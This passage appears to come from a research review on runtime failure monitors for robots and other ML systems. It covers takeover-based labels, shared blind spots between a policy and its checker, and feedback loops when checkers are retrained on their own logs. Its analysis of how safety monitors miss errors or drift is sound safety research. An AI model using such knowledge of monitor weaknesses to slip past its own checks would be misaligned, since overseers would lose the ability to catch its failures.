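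Liu and colleagues retrained their 2023 monitor, Sirius-RM, after each round of work. It learned to recognize failures entirely from human takeovers. They wanted to avoid collecting real failures, which can be dangerous, so they labeled the states just before each takeover as failures, reasoning that this was when a person judged the robot to be in trouble. The classifier sorts states into failure, normal operation and human control. They found that failures and human corrections often occur in similar states, and that separating the two made the classifier more accurate.

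In use, Sirius-RM generates 200 possible continuations of ten steps each with a learned model of the scene, and the classifier scores them. The system calls a person if at least five of the last ten states look like failures, or if the predicted states are too far from anything in the original human demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues tested the system over three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones. The first round needed constant human supervision to produce the labels. The table gives the combined success rates of the robot and its human helper in the third round. ThriftyDAgger, the comparison method, learns a risk score from additional runs in which the policy is allowed to fail.

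| Task | Sirius-RM | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee-pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The number of interventions was kept similar for the two methods, so extra human help alone does not explain Sirius-RM's better results. Because the results measure completed tasks, they are good evidence that takeover labels can make a monitor useful.

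The evidence on the monitor's accuracy is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared the periods it flagged with those a human supervisor considered failures. The overlap was 0.21 to 0.32, where 1 means identical periods, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the best alternative on each task. This measures agreement with only one person's judgement per task, so a monitor could score well by learning that person's habits, including mistaken ones. The tasks were also slow, and a person could easily correct an error.

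A known weakness of takeover labels is that people react late. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. Its training labels start each failure 1.5 seconds before the operator took control. The monitor also ignores the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, when it is unclear whether the robot was already in trouble.

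The dataset had 134 recorded runs with 333 takeovers, and 24 runs were kept for testing. One version of the monitor learned only from hand-labeled mistakes, and another also learned from takeovers. Adding the takeover labels raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.82 and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. (Average precision is the share of flagged frames that are correct, averaged over the possible thresholds, and a perfect monitor scores 1.) With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal frames, the version trained with takeovers detected 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, compared with 35% for the other version.

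However, the test labels also came from takeovers. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore measures agreement with where the operator intervened, not failure independently. Some of the gain may come from learning the patterns in takeover labels, which the version with hand-marked mistakes was not trained on. The median warning time, which doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds, is less open to this objection because it is measured to the recorded moment of takeover.

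Sa and colleagues also report that the monitor's predictions come several seconds after the true failure. If they did in these runs, operators who took control two seconds after a prediction were much slower than the 1.5 seconds used in the adjustment, and many labels still start too late.

Another way to deal with reaction time is to stop the operator from choosing when to take over. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) let a policy fail in simulation, where any saved moment can be restored exactly. An annotator marked an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames long, in which the failure must have begun. Software then picked ten random frames from that interval, and a person took over from each one. The starting points therefore don't depend on how alert or nervous the operator was. But one person did all the marking and takeovers, so the data can't be used to measure how much two people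 would disagree. The method also requires rewinding the scene, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examines how much operators differ. In the study, 27 people watched the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, and each person could intervene once per recording. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Those who knew the robot gave it more time to recover on its own and waited until closer to the point at which it was actually stuck.

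The same robot behaviour can get a different label depending on who is watching. If novices staff the warehouse at night, a checker trained on takeovers may overestimate the danger of darkness. Labels can also drift as people get used to the robot. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the Sirius-RM labels to many household tasks and refitted the failure classifier on the latest takeovers after each round, so that it would follow the operators' current view of risk. If operators become overconfident, a classifier trained this way will tend to underestimate risk too.

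An early takeover may also be unnecessary, and the log cannot show this because it has no record of the robot continuing alone. *Body and Soul* (2026) compares a robot policy's attempts at the same scenes alone and with an AI supervisor, Astra, which could intervene. Astra rescued 35 of the 79 solo failures whose cause was clear. But 11 scenes that the policy had completed alone failed under supervision, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, which made a second try impossible. In another, Astra apparently mistook normal work for a stall and told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

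Some of those 11 attempts might have failed anyway, since a policy does not perform the same way every time. In the three gripper cases, though, the intervention made recovery impossible. An ordinary log would show a takeover followed by a failure, and a team could easily blame the policy for the failure.

Finally, people can't take over when they fail to notice a problem. In tests for *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator tightened bolts by remote control, with force feedback and a live display of the tightening torque. The success rate was 95%, and the only failure happened when the robot collided with itself without the operator noticing. Someone supervising several robots at once would probably miss more. With takeover labels, an unnoticed failure counts as normal operation unless another record shows otherwise. Sirius-RM runs this risk after its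 first round, because people then watch only when the monitor alerts them and are less likely to see a failure it did not predict.

### Recordings that end soon after the failure begins

Even when an operator correctly stops a failing robot, the recording may contain very little of the failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a policy's internal activations and tested it in simulation and on a real arm that placed a pot and lid on a stove or stacked cups. The operator stopped the real arm about two seconds after a failure began, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after that point. In the simulated runs used for comparison, failed attempts continued to the time limit, and the share was 64 to 66%.

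This difference matters because the monitor learns failure only from frames after the onset. For the 11 failed stove attempts, those frames add up to roughly 22 seconds of footage. The main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, and the uncertainty ranges for both included chance performance. In the simulated runs, it scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

Two checks by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the small number of real attempts does not explain the result. When they cut the simulated training data to the same numbers of successes and failures as the real data, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. When they trained the real-robot monitor on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, its performance did not improve as the number grew. They conclude that more attempts of the same kind would not help and that the robot data need to include full-length failures.

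That conclusion is plausible, but the simulated and real tests also used different policies and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recording length. Cutting the simulated recordings two seconds after each failure began would be a more direct test. Even with the short recordings, the best monitor that Ahmed and colleagues had specified in advance caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. On the cup task, the best such monitor caught all six failures involving the second cup but none of the four involving the first. In those four, the operator had stopped the arm before it reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise.

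Podolinsky and colleagues trained on the run-up to a failure and discarded the rest, whereas Ahmed and colleagues left the run-up out because the policy may still have been working normally. A team that leaves it out loses most of its failure examples when operators intervene quickly. The team could collect more by letting the robot fail for longer, which is acceptable with plastic cups but hardly with a forklift.

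### When caution makes a hazard look harmless

Many interventions change an outcome without hiding it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that relied on the model could have sent home some of the patients in greatest danger.

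The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and Caruana and colleagues list several ways to correct their handling of asthma. The team could have left out patients with asthma, removed asthma from the inputs, or labelled all asthma patients as deaths to reflect the care they had needed. The last option confuses treatment with its outcome, much as counting every robot stop as a collision does. The team rejected the networks instead, because nobody could tell what other patterns like the asthma one they had learned.

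When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to records of 14,199 patients, the asthma effect appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care, and suggested removing or editing these parts of the model if further investigation confirmed this explanation.

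*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues against treating this as a defect to fix by hand. The original 1997 model predicted deaths on the stated assumption that patients would receive usual hospital care. The error was using its predictions to judge what would happen to patients without that care. On this view, changing the asthma weight corrects one visible effect of this mismatch but leaves the mismatch in place for every other variable.

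The same thing can happen with a robot that slows down near hazards. Suppose the warehouse robots drop to walking pace wherever a staff walkway crosses their aisle, and this cuts the chance of a collision there from 2% to 0.05%. In open aisles, where they drive at full speed, the chance is 0.1%. Walkways then look half as dangerous as open aisles in the log, and a checker may learn to treat the painted floor markings as a sign of safety. If the team later uses the checker's scores to decide where robots can stop slowing down, it will choose the walkways among the first places, and collisions there would become 40 times as frequent.

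The 0.05% figure is correct for robots that slow down. It can be used to predict next month's collisions under the same rules, but not to decide whether the rules are necessary. Recording speed as part of the action a would separate slowed crossings from full-speed ones, but only if some robots crossed walkways at full speed.

Unexpected patterns in outcome data can sometimes reveal this kind of distortion. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reanalyses pneumonia records from 1989, looking for points where the death rate jumps suddenly or falls even though the illness is getting worse. For example, the underlying risk probably rises smoothly with blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, so a jump at a particular value suggests that doctors start a different treatment there.

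A robotics team could similarly plot collision rate against distance to the nearest person. If the robots start braking at two metres, the recorded rate may drop just inside that distance, even though the underlying danger is greater there. The drop would show where braking affects outcomes, but not how many collisions would happen without it.

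## Blind spots shared by the robot and its checker

A checker adds safety only if it catches some of the policy's mistakes. Gaps in the checker's training log therefore do the most harm when the policy has the same gaps, because nothing then catches the policy's mistakes in those cases.

Suppose the warehouse robots mishandle one hazard in 1,000 and the checker misses 10% of hazards. If these errors are independent, the checker also misses 10% of the mishandled hazards, leaving one undetected error per 10,000 hazards. But a hazard that is difficult for the robots may well be difficult for the checker too. If the checker misses 60% of the hazards that the robots mishandle, there are six undetected errors per 10,000.

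In general, let A = 1 if the policy mishandles a hazard and B = 1 if the checker overlooks it. Then

P(A = 1 and B = 1) = P(A = 1) × P(B = 1) + Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the rate of joint errors minus the rate expected if A and B were independent. In the example, it is 0.0006 − 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0005. A negative covariance would be ideal, because the checker would then be unusually good at catching this policy's mistakes.

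A harmful covariance can look negligible. In the example, the correlation between A and B is only about 0.05, yet it makes undetected errors six times as common. Testing the checker on hazards in general would not reveal the problem either, because the policy handles nearly all of them correctly, and the checker misses 9.95% of those.

The two components don't need any parts in common for this to happen. It is enough that the same conditions are hard for both, as darkness is in this invented breakdown:

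| Lighting | Share of hazards | Policy mishandles | Checker overlooks | Undetected errors per 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 0.01% | 4% | 0.04 |
| Dark | 10% | 0.91% | 64% | 5.8 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 5.9 |

Within each row for light and dark, the errors are independent. The dependence appears only in the total.

### Separately written programs that failed together

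Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system follows the majority. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of it in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

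Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

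Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. The table shows how three of the Irvine programs would have done as its backup.

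| Backup | Its own failures in a million cases | Version 8's failures on which it also failed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 of 323 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 of 323 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 of 323 |

Version 20 was right on 99.9% of all cases and wrong on every case where version 8 needed help. Version 22 failed ten times as often overall and would have been a far better partner. (A program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same case in different ways. Comparing their outputs might still have exposed some of these errors.)

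About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by computing an angle, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest, more worryingly for anyone who relies on testing, that ordinary tests remove the one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones.

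The experiment used short programs written by students for a single application. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The debate is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code. Versions written by one language model would probably share more faults than those written by 27 students.

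### How a policy and its checker come to share errors

The simplest cause of shared blind spots is training the robot and its checker on the same logs. If the logs contain no collisions with the low trailer, neither can learn about such collisions from the logs, even if their network designs differ.

Sharing sensors can also give the policy and the checker the same blind spot. When the laser scanner sweeps above the trailer's bed, both receive the readings of an empty aisle. A checker with its own camera near the floor might detect the trailer, even with much cruder software.

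Information can also disappear after the sensors have captured it. A neural network turns an image of situation x into a list of numbers, its representation φ(x), and later stages receive only that list. If φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then any checker that computes its score from φ must give the two situations the same score for the same action, however it was trained. With more data, the score approaches the average danger of the situations that share a representation.

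*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a car trained in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's software represents an ambulance as a big white car and drives on when it should pull over. More training in that simulator cannot help, because the representation has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a big white car. The car also cannot rely on its own uncertainty estimate, which may be low in these situations.

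By their definition, an observation is a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces it. An observation can therefore have any number of good outcomes and still be a blind spot, but one bad outcome is enough to prove that it is.

A model can still learn where to ask for help if its blind spots correlate with something it can observe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in two simple video games. In one, the player catches falling fruit, and some fruit on the right half of the screen is harmful but looks the same to the player as safe fruit. A second model, trained on labels from an overseer who could tell the fruit apart, can at least learn to be wary of the right half.

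The models' performance depended heavily on how the labels were collected. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of blind spots found, and is 1 for a perfect model. With a strict overseer, models trained on labels from randomly chosen situations scored 0.99 on situations absent from training. Those trained on labels from corrections during the player's own games scored 0.46, because the games covered a biased selection of situations. A deployment log has the same weakness, since the policy decides where the robot goes.

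Teams often build both the policy and the checker on the same pretrained vision network, because training a new one takes far more data. Both components then share that network's representation errors. If it represents a glass door the same way as an open doorway, neither component can distinguish them. Training the checker's final layers on separate logs cannot restore the difference, but fine-tuning the whole network might if the logs include correctly labeled glass doors.

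When the robot's perception software produces those labels, they also repeat its mistakes. Suppose people stood dangerously close to the robot in 1,000 recorded crossings, and the software failed to detect them in 50. Automatic labels would mark 950 crossings as dangerous and 50 as clear. A checker that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate would be 5%, because it would miss the same 50 crossings as the software. A bump sensor, or a person reviewing the raw video, can supply labels without this flaw.

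### Monitors that read the policy's own activations

Some failure monitors share the policy's network by design. The detector in *SAFE*, for example, reads the activations of a VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into an action.

A detector that reads the policy's activations can pick up signs of trouble early. For one policy in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first time step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the warnings probably reflected a difficult scene or instruction more than a mistake. The activations were also more informative than the policy's own confidence. On unseen tasks, scores based on the probabilities that two VLAs assigned to their chosen outputs had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62. The better *SAFE* detector reached 0.78 on the same two VLAs.

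The detector's lead over other methods that use the activations was smaller. Averaged over all the simulated tests, it scored 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for a method that measures how close the current activations are to stored ones from past successes and failures. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the detector scored 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on tasks held out of training. A plot of the real arm's activations showed no clear separation between successes and failures. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks may have been too varied for their failures to look alike, but does not test this.

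A detector of this kind can use only what the policy represents. If a VLA mistakes a pen for the marker it should pick up, its activations may look much like those of a successful attempt, which would keep the failure score low. *SAFE*'s results already reflect some of this dependence, because the policy itself produced the test failures, but they can't reflect failures in conditions that the tests left out.

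Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared two monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The internal monitor compares the network's activations with the range found in correct detections. The image monitor works without the network, checking simple properties of the picture such as brightness and how many edges are visible.

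The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, but the internal monitor raised false alarms on only 6.6% of images, compared with 15% for the image monitor. When Dario and colleagues added strong artificial noise, the network's error rate rose to 81.6%, and the internal monitor caught only 6% of the errors. They attribute this drop to the monitor's close tie to the network, which the noise also disturbs.

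The image monitor caught every error in the noisy images, but only by rejecting all of the images, including the 18.4% that the network had read correctly. With a medium level of blur resembling frosted glass, both monitors missed about 85% of the errors. The ordinary images provide the best argument for using both monitors. Together, the monitors caught 35% of the errors in those images, close to the 36% expected if their misses were independent.

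### Waymo's shared model and separate validation layer

Waymo shares one model across several jobs but also uses a separate check. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model, a large general model that the company adapts to three jobs. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic for training and testing, and the Critic looks for poor driving. For each job, Waymo first builds a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it.

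Waymo presents this common base as a strength, because the three systems develop together. But an error in the foundation model could also spread to all three. If the model represented some kind of road closure incorrectly, the Driver might enter it, the Simulator might never generate a realistic version, and the Critic might rate the drive as normal. Waymo argues that a discerning Critic prevents the Driver from "grading its own homework". Training for a different job may make the Critic's errors differ from the Driver's, but because both come from the same foundation model, this has to be measured rather than assumed.

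Waymo's case for independence rests mainly on the onboard validation layer, which can reject a path before the car follows it. The layer applies physical limits and traffic laws, which don't come from the Driver's learned habits. The cars also carry cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, so one type of sensor can make up for another's weaknesses. Waymo argues that a single network from raw sensor data to steering commands is too hard to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

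The argument is sound for planning errors. If the Driver has detected a pedestrian and still proposes a path through that spot, a simple geometric test can reject the path. It is less clear what happens when the Driver has not detected the pedestrian. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the foundation model produces "signals for trajectory validation", and its lists of objects and road features allow validation while the car is driving. If the validation layer relies on those lists, it tests the path against what the Driver has detected.

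The 2026 recalls include both types of error. At the flooded road in San Antonio, the car had detected the water, so even a checker that shared its perception could have stopped it if it had a suitable rule. At the ramp closures in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs, so a checker with the same perception would probably have failed too.

Outsiders cannot tell how independent the layer is, because Waymo does not disclose in either post which sensors and networks the layer uses, what data it learned from, or how often it misses a dangerous path. The company reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole system. The reduction could come from a very effective layer or from a Driver that seldom needs one.

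### Measuring the dependence

The most useful number is the checker's miss rate on the policy's actual errors. Dividing it by the checker's miss rate on hazards in general gives a simple measure of dependence, which is 1 if the errors are independent and 6 in the example at the start of this section. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) follows the same principle by evaluating a monitor on what it changes for the model it watches. In the example, the policy makes ten errors per 10,000 hazards. The checker catches four (the "safety gain") and misses six (the "residual hazard"). A third measure, "availability cost", covers the useful work lost to false alarms.

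Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured this miss rate in a driving simulator. They let a learned controller drive without a monitor, usually until it crashed, and then replayed the same drive with emergency braking available for the last two seconds. Their monitor was a conventional program with its own lidar, so it shared no network or sensor with the controller.

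Even so, its miss rate depended heavily on the controller. In the lightest traffic, it failed to prevent 24% of the crashes that an early version of the controller would have caused, and 43% of those that the best version would have caused. Further training had mostly removed the crashes that braking could prevent. With the monitor, the best version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over four traffic levels, compared with 0.154 for the early version. The simulated cars were very immature, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. A miss rate measured with one controller may therefore be wrong for another.

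A team can detect strong dependence between the checker's errors and the policy's from a small number of policy errors. If a checker misses 10% of hazards in general and its errors are independent of the policy's, it should miss about two of 20 policy errors, and has only a 1% chance of missing six or more. A checker that misses 60% of the policy's errors would miss about 12. But if the policy makes one error per 1,000 hazards, the team needs about 20,000 hazards to collect 20 errors. The team also has to keep those errors out of the checker's training data, label them without using the robot's own perception, and include errors that the checker would have stopped.

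Proving that dependence is negligible is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Joint failures would be too rare to observe in any realistic amount of testing.

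## How a checker's decisions change its next training data

Teams retrain the policy and the checker from time to time, so the feedback loop between a checker and its log can run for many rounds.

Let Pₜ be the policy and Cₜ the checker in round t, which might last a month. Running them together produces a log Lₜ, and the team trains the next versions on it:

Lₜ = G(Pₜ, Cₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = train policy on Lₜ, and Cₜ₊₁ = train checker on Lₜ

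G stands for everything that turns two programs into a log, including the aisles, the loads, the staff and the rules for labelling. A checker that stops robots changes what gets logged, so it violates ordinary machine learning's assumption that the data would be the same whichever model the team deployed. Moving the alarm threshold between rounds also changes the log, even if the model stays the same.

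### Stable models and best models

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cycles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their theory has a single model with parameters θ, so applying it to a checker means holding the policy fixed. G(θ) is the data that result from deploying θ. Retraining chooses the θ with the lowest average error on G(θₜ), the data from the previous model. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. The optimal model is the one with the lowest error on the data it produces. Retraining doesn't search for the optimal model because it treats the latest log as fixed, even though a different model would have produced a different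 log.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that forecasting a chance f of heads makes the true chance 0.6 + 0.2f. A forecast of 0.7 makes the true chance 0.74, a forecast of 0.74 makes it 0.748, and retraining settles at 0.75, where the forecast equals the true chance. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the chance of heads, which is then 0.77, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. It makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

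"Optimal" therefore means only that the predictions fit the outcomes well. A checker could achieve that by making outcomes predictable without making them safer.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. If one of the convergence conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results, again under suitable conditions, for several models that retrain at the same time, as a policy and its checker often do. A stopping threshold can violate the condition about small changes, because a tiny difference in estimated risk can determine whether the checker stops a whole class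 of crossings.

### The blind corners over several months

Suppose the warehouse team chooses one setting for all blind corners each month, based on the collision rate in the previous month's log. If the estimated rate is below 0.5%, the team switches the checker off there. Between 0.5% and 5%, the checker is selective and, as in the one-month example, stops 80 of the 100 crossings that would end in a collision and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Above 5%, it stops every crossing. The true risk without intervention is always 1%.

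| Setting this month | Collisions this month | Next month, if stops count as safe | Next month, if stops count as collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 100 | Estimate 1%, selective | Estimate 1%, selective |
| Selective | 20 | Estimate 0.20%, off | Estimate 10.9%, stops everything |
| Stops everything | 0 | Estimate 0%, off | Estimate 100%, stops everything |

If the checker starts out selective and the team counts stops as safe, monthly collisions alternate between 20 and 100, starting at 20. The average is 60 a month, three times what it would be if the team had left the checker unchanged. Retraining always moves the checker from one of the three settings to another, so there is no stable model. Dropping the stops from the data gives the same pattern, because the estimate after a selective month is then 0.22%, still below 0.5%.

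If the team counts stops as collisions, the checker stops everything from the second month on. Every crossing then gets the label "collision", which confirms the estimate of 100%, and no robot passes a blind corner again. This model is stable, and it is also optimal by Perdomo and colleagues' measure, since its predictions match every label. The team could not tell from the log that 9,900 of the 10,000 stops each month were unnecessary.

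The direction of drift therefore depends on the labelling rule. With the true outcomes, the estimate would be 1% every month and the checker would stay selective, but the team cannot see what would have happened if the stopped robots had been allowed to continue. Learning theorists call this problem, in which only one of two decisions reveals the outcome, "apple tasting".

Training on all past months, a common precaution, doesn't correct the labels. If stops count as safe, the pooled estimate is 0.6% after two months and 0.47% after three. The estimate keeps crossing the 0.5% limit, so the team keeps switching the checker on and off, and collisions average about 50 a month in the long run. If stops count as collisions, the pooled estimate is 55% after two months, so the checker continues to refuse everything.

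A real checker scores each crossing separately, so it would probably drift more gradually and at some corners before others.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a smoother kind of feedback, in which the outcome shifts in proportion to the prediction. If the deployed model's estimate is h, the average outcome is

s + βh

where s is the part of the outcome that the model does not influence. A positive β makes predictions self-fulfilling. A negative β makes them self-negating, as when a traffic app recommends a clear road and the drivers who follow its advice jam it. Retraining with squared error replaces h with s + βh each round. It converges to s/(1 − β) if β is between −1 and 1.

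A checker that prevents collisions has a negative β. If s is 1% and β is −0.5, the estimates are 1%, 0.5%, 0.75%, 0.625% and so on, settling at 0.67%. This is an accurate collision rate for robots that the checker protects, but a third lower than the risk without the checker. If β is −1, the estimates alternate between 1% and 0% forever, much as they do for the blind corners when stops count as safe.

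Hardt shows that regularisation, a standard penalty on large estimates, can stop the alternation. The penalty divides each new estimate by 1 + δ, where the team chooses δ, and retraining then converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β = −1 and δ = 1, the estimates settle at 0.33%. This is far too low as a measure of danger, so the team would have to scale it back up by a factor that depends on β.

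In this model, three successive estimates are enough to work out β and s. In the series 1%, 0.5%, 0.75%, the changes are −0.5 and +0.25 percentage points. Their ratio gives β = −0.5, and then s = 0.5% + 0.5 × 1% = 1%, which is the risk without the checker. The method works on real logs only if the feedback is proportional and constant over time, and every version of the checker leaves the same kinds of case in the data. With a sharp stopping threshold, the feedback is not proportional. If the checker also stops every robot with a tall load and the team drops stopped crossings, the log loses those cases. The method seems better suited to a checker that only issues warnings or slows the robot down.

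### Medical models that prevent what they predict

Medical researchers have studied these loops more than roboticists have, because hospitals act on predictions and then use the resulting records to judge and update the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example for each direction. In one, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the pressure doesn't fall, and the warning looks like a mistake in the records.

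The other example concerns ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of transplant patients, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least 10%. The group no longer gets the treatment, more of its members die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it. Similarly, if a checker stops every crossing at a corner, its logs would not show whether a mirror installed there later had made crossing safer.

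In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured the first kind of loop in simulations. They took a published hospital model and changed its data so that some of the patients it flagged received an extra treatment, which sometimes prevented the bad outcome. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In another set of simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made the share of bad outcomes the model appeared to catch off by about 40%, and the share of its alarms that appeared correct off by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working well.

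Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction. If E is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes, and P(A) is the share of cases with an alarm, then

true share of correct alarms = observed share − E / P(A)

At the blind corners, a selective month has 20 collisions instead of 100, so E is −0.8 percentage points. The checker stops 10.7% of crossings, and none of those ends in a collision. The formula gives 0 + 0.8/10.7, or 7.5%, which is correct.

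E is hard to estimate. The warehouse team could compare its current logs with those from before it installed the checker, so the old logs are worth keeping, but the comparison works only if nothing else has changed since. Ansari and colleagues estimate how much the treatment itself helps by assuming that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which the data cannot confirm. Robot logs also lack positivity because an automatic stop applies to every flagged crossing, whereas some flagged patients go untreated.

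A model can also do harm while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment. The patients who would have benefited most now die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUROC.

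Their analysis covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, where everyone previously received the same treatment. If the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the high-risk group, a fall in AUROC means the model is helping and a rise means it is doing harm. The equivalent for a robot is adding a checker where nothing intervened before. If the checker works, its AUROC on the recorded outcomes should fall, so a team that automatically restores the old version after such a fall could remove a good checker. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predicted risks are accurate both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed no outcomes.

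### Failures that vanish as the robot improves

The data can also become less useful without interventions. As a policy improves, it fails less often, so recent logs contain fewer failures to learn from.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) demonstrated the problem in programs that learn by trial and error. In one test, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it walks over the edge at the top. A standard learning program soon found a good strategy and stopped falling. As training continued, falls became such a small part of its data that the program forgot about the edge, went back to always walking uphill, and died again. Heavy penalties for dying do not prevent this, because they have no effect once the deaths have dropped out of the training data.

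Their remedy was a second network, the "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It learns from two stores of data, one for the moments just before a catastrophe and one for safe moments. Each training batch draws equally from both, however rare catastrophes have become. The main program then loses reward for entering states that the fear model rates as dangerous. On the hill, every program with a fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts.

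The separate store did not explain the improvement by itself, because the standard program did no better when Lipton and colleagues showed it its old catastrophes more often. The fear model also had to cover enough time before each catastrophe. In a pole-balancing task, versions that recognised danger only five moves ahead did so too late to help. The program with a fear model scored more points than the standard program in all three Atari video games, but in one of them, *Seaquest*, it died about as often.

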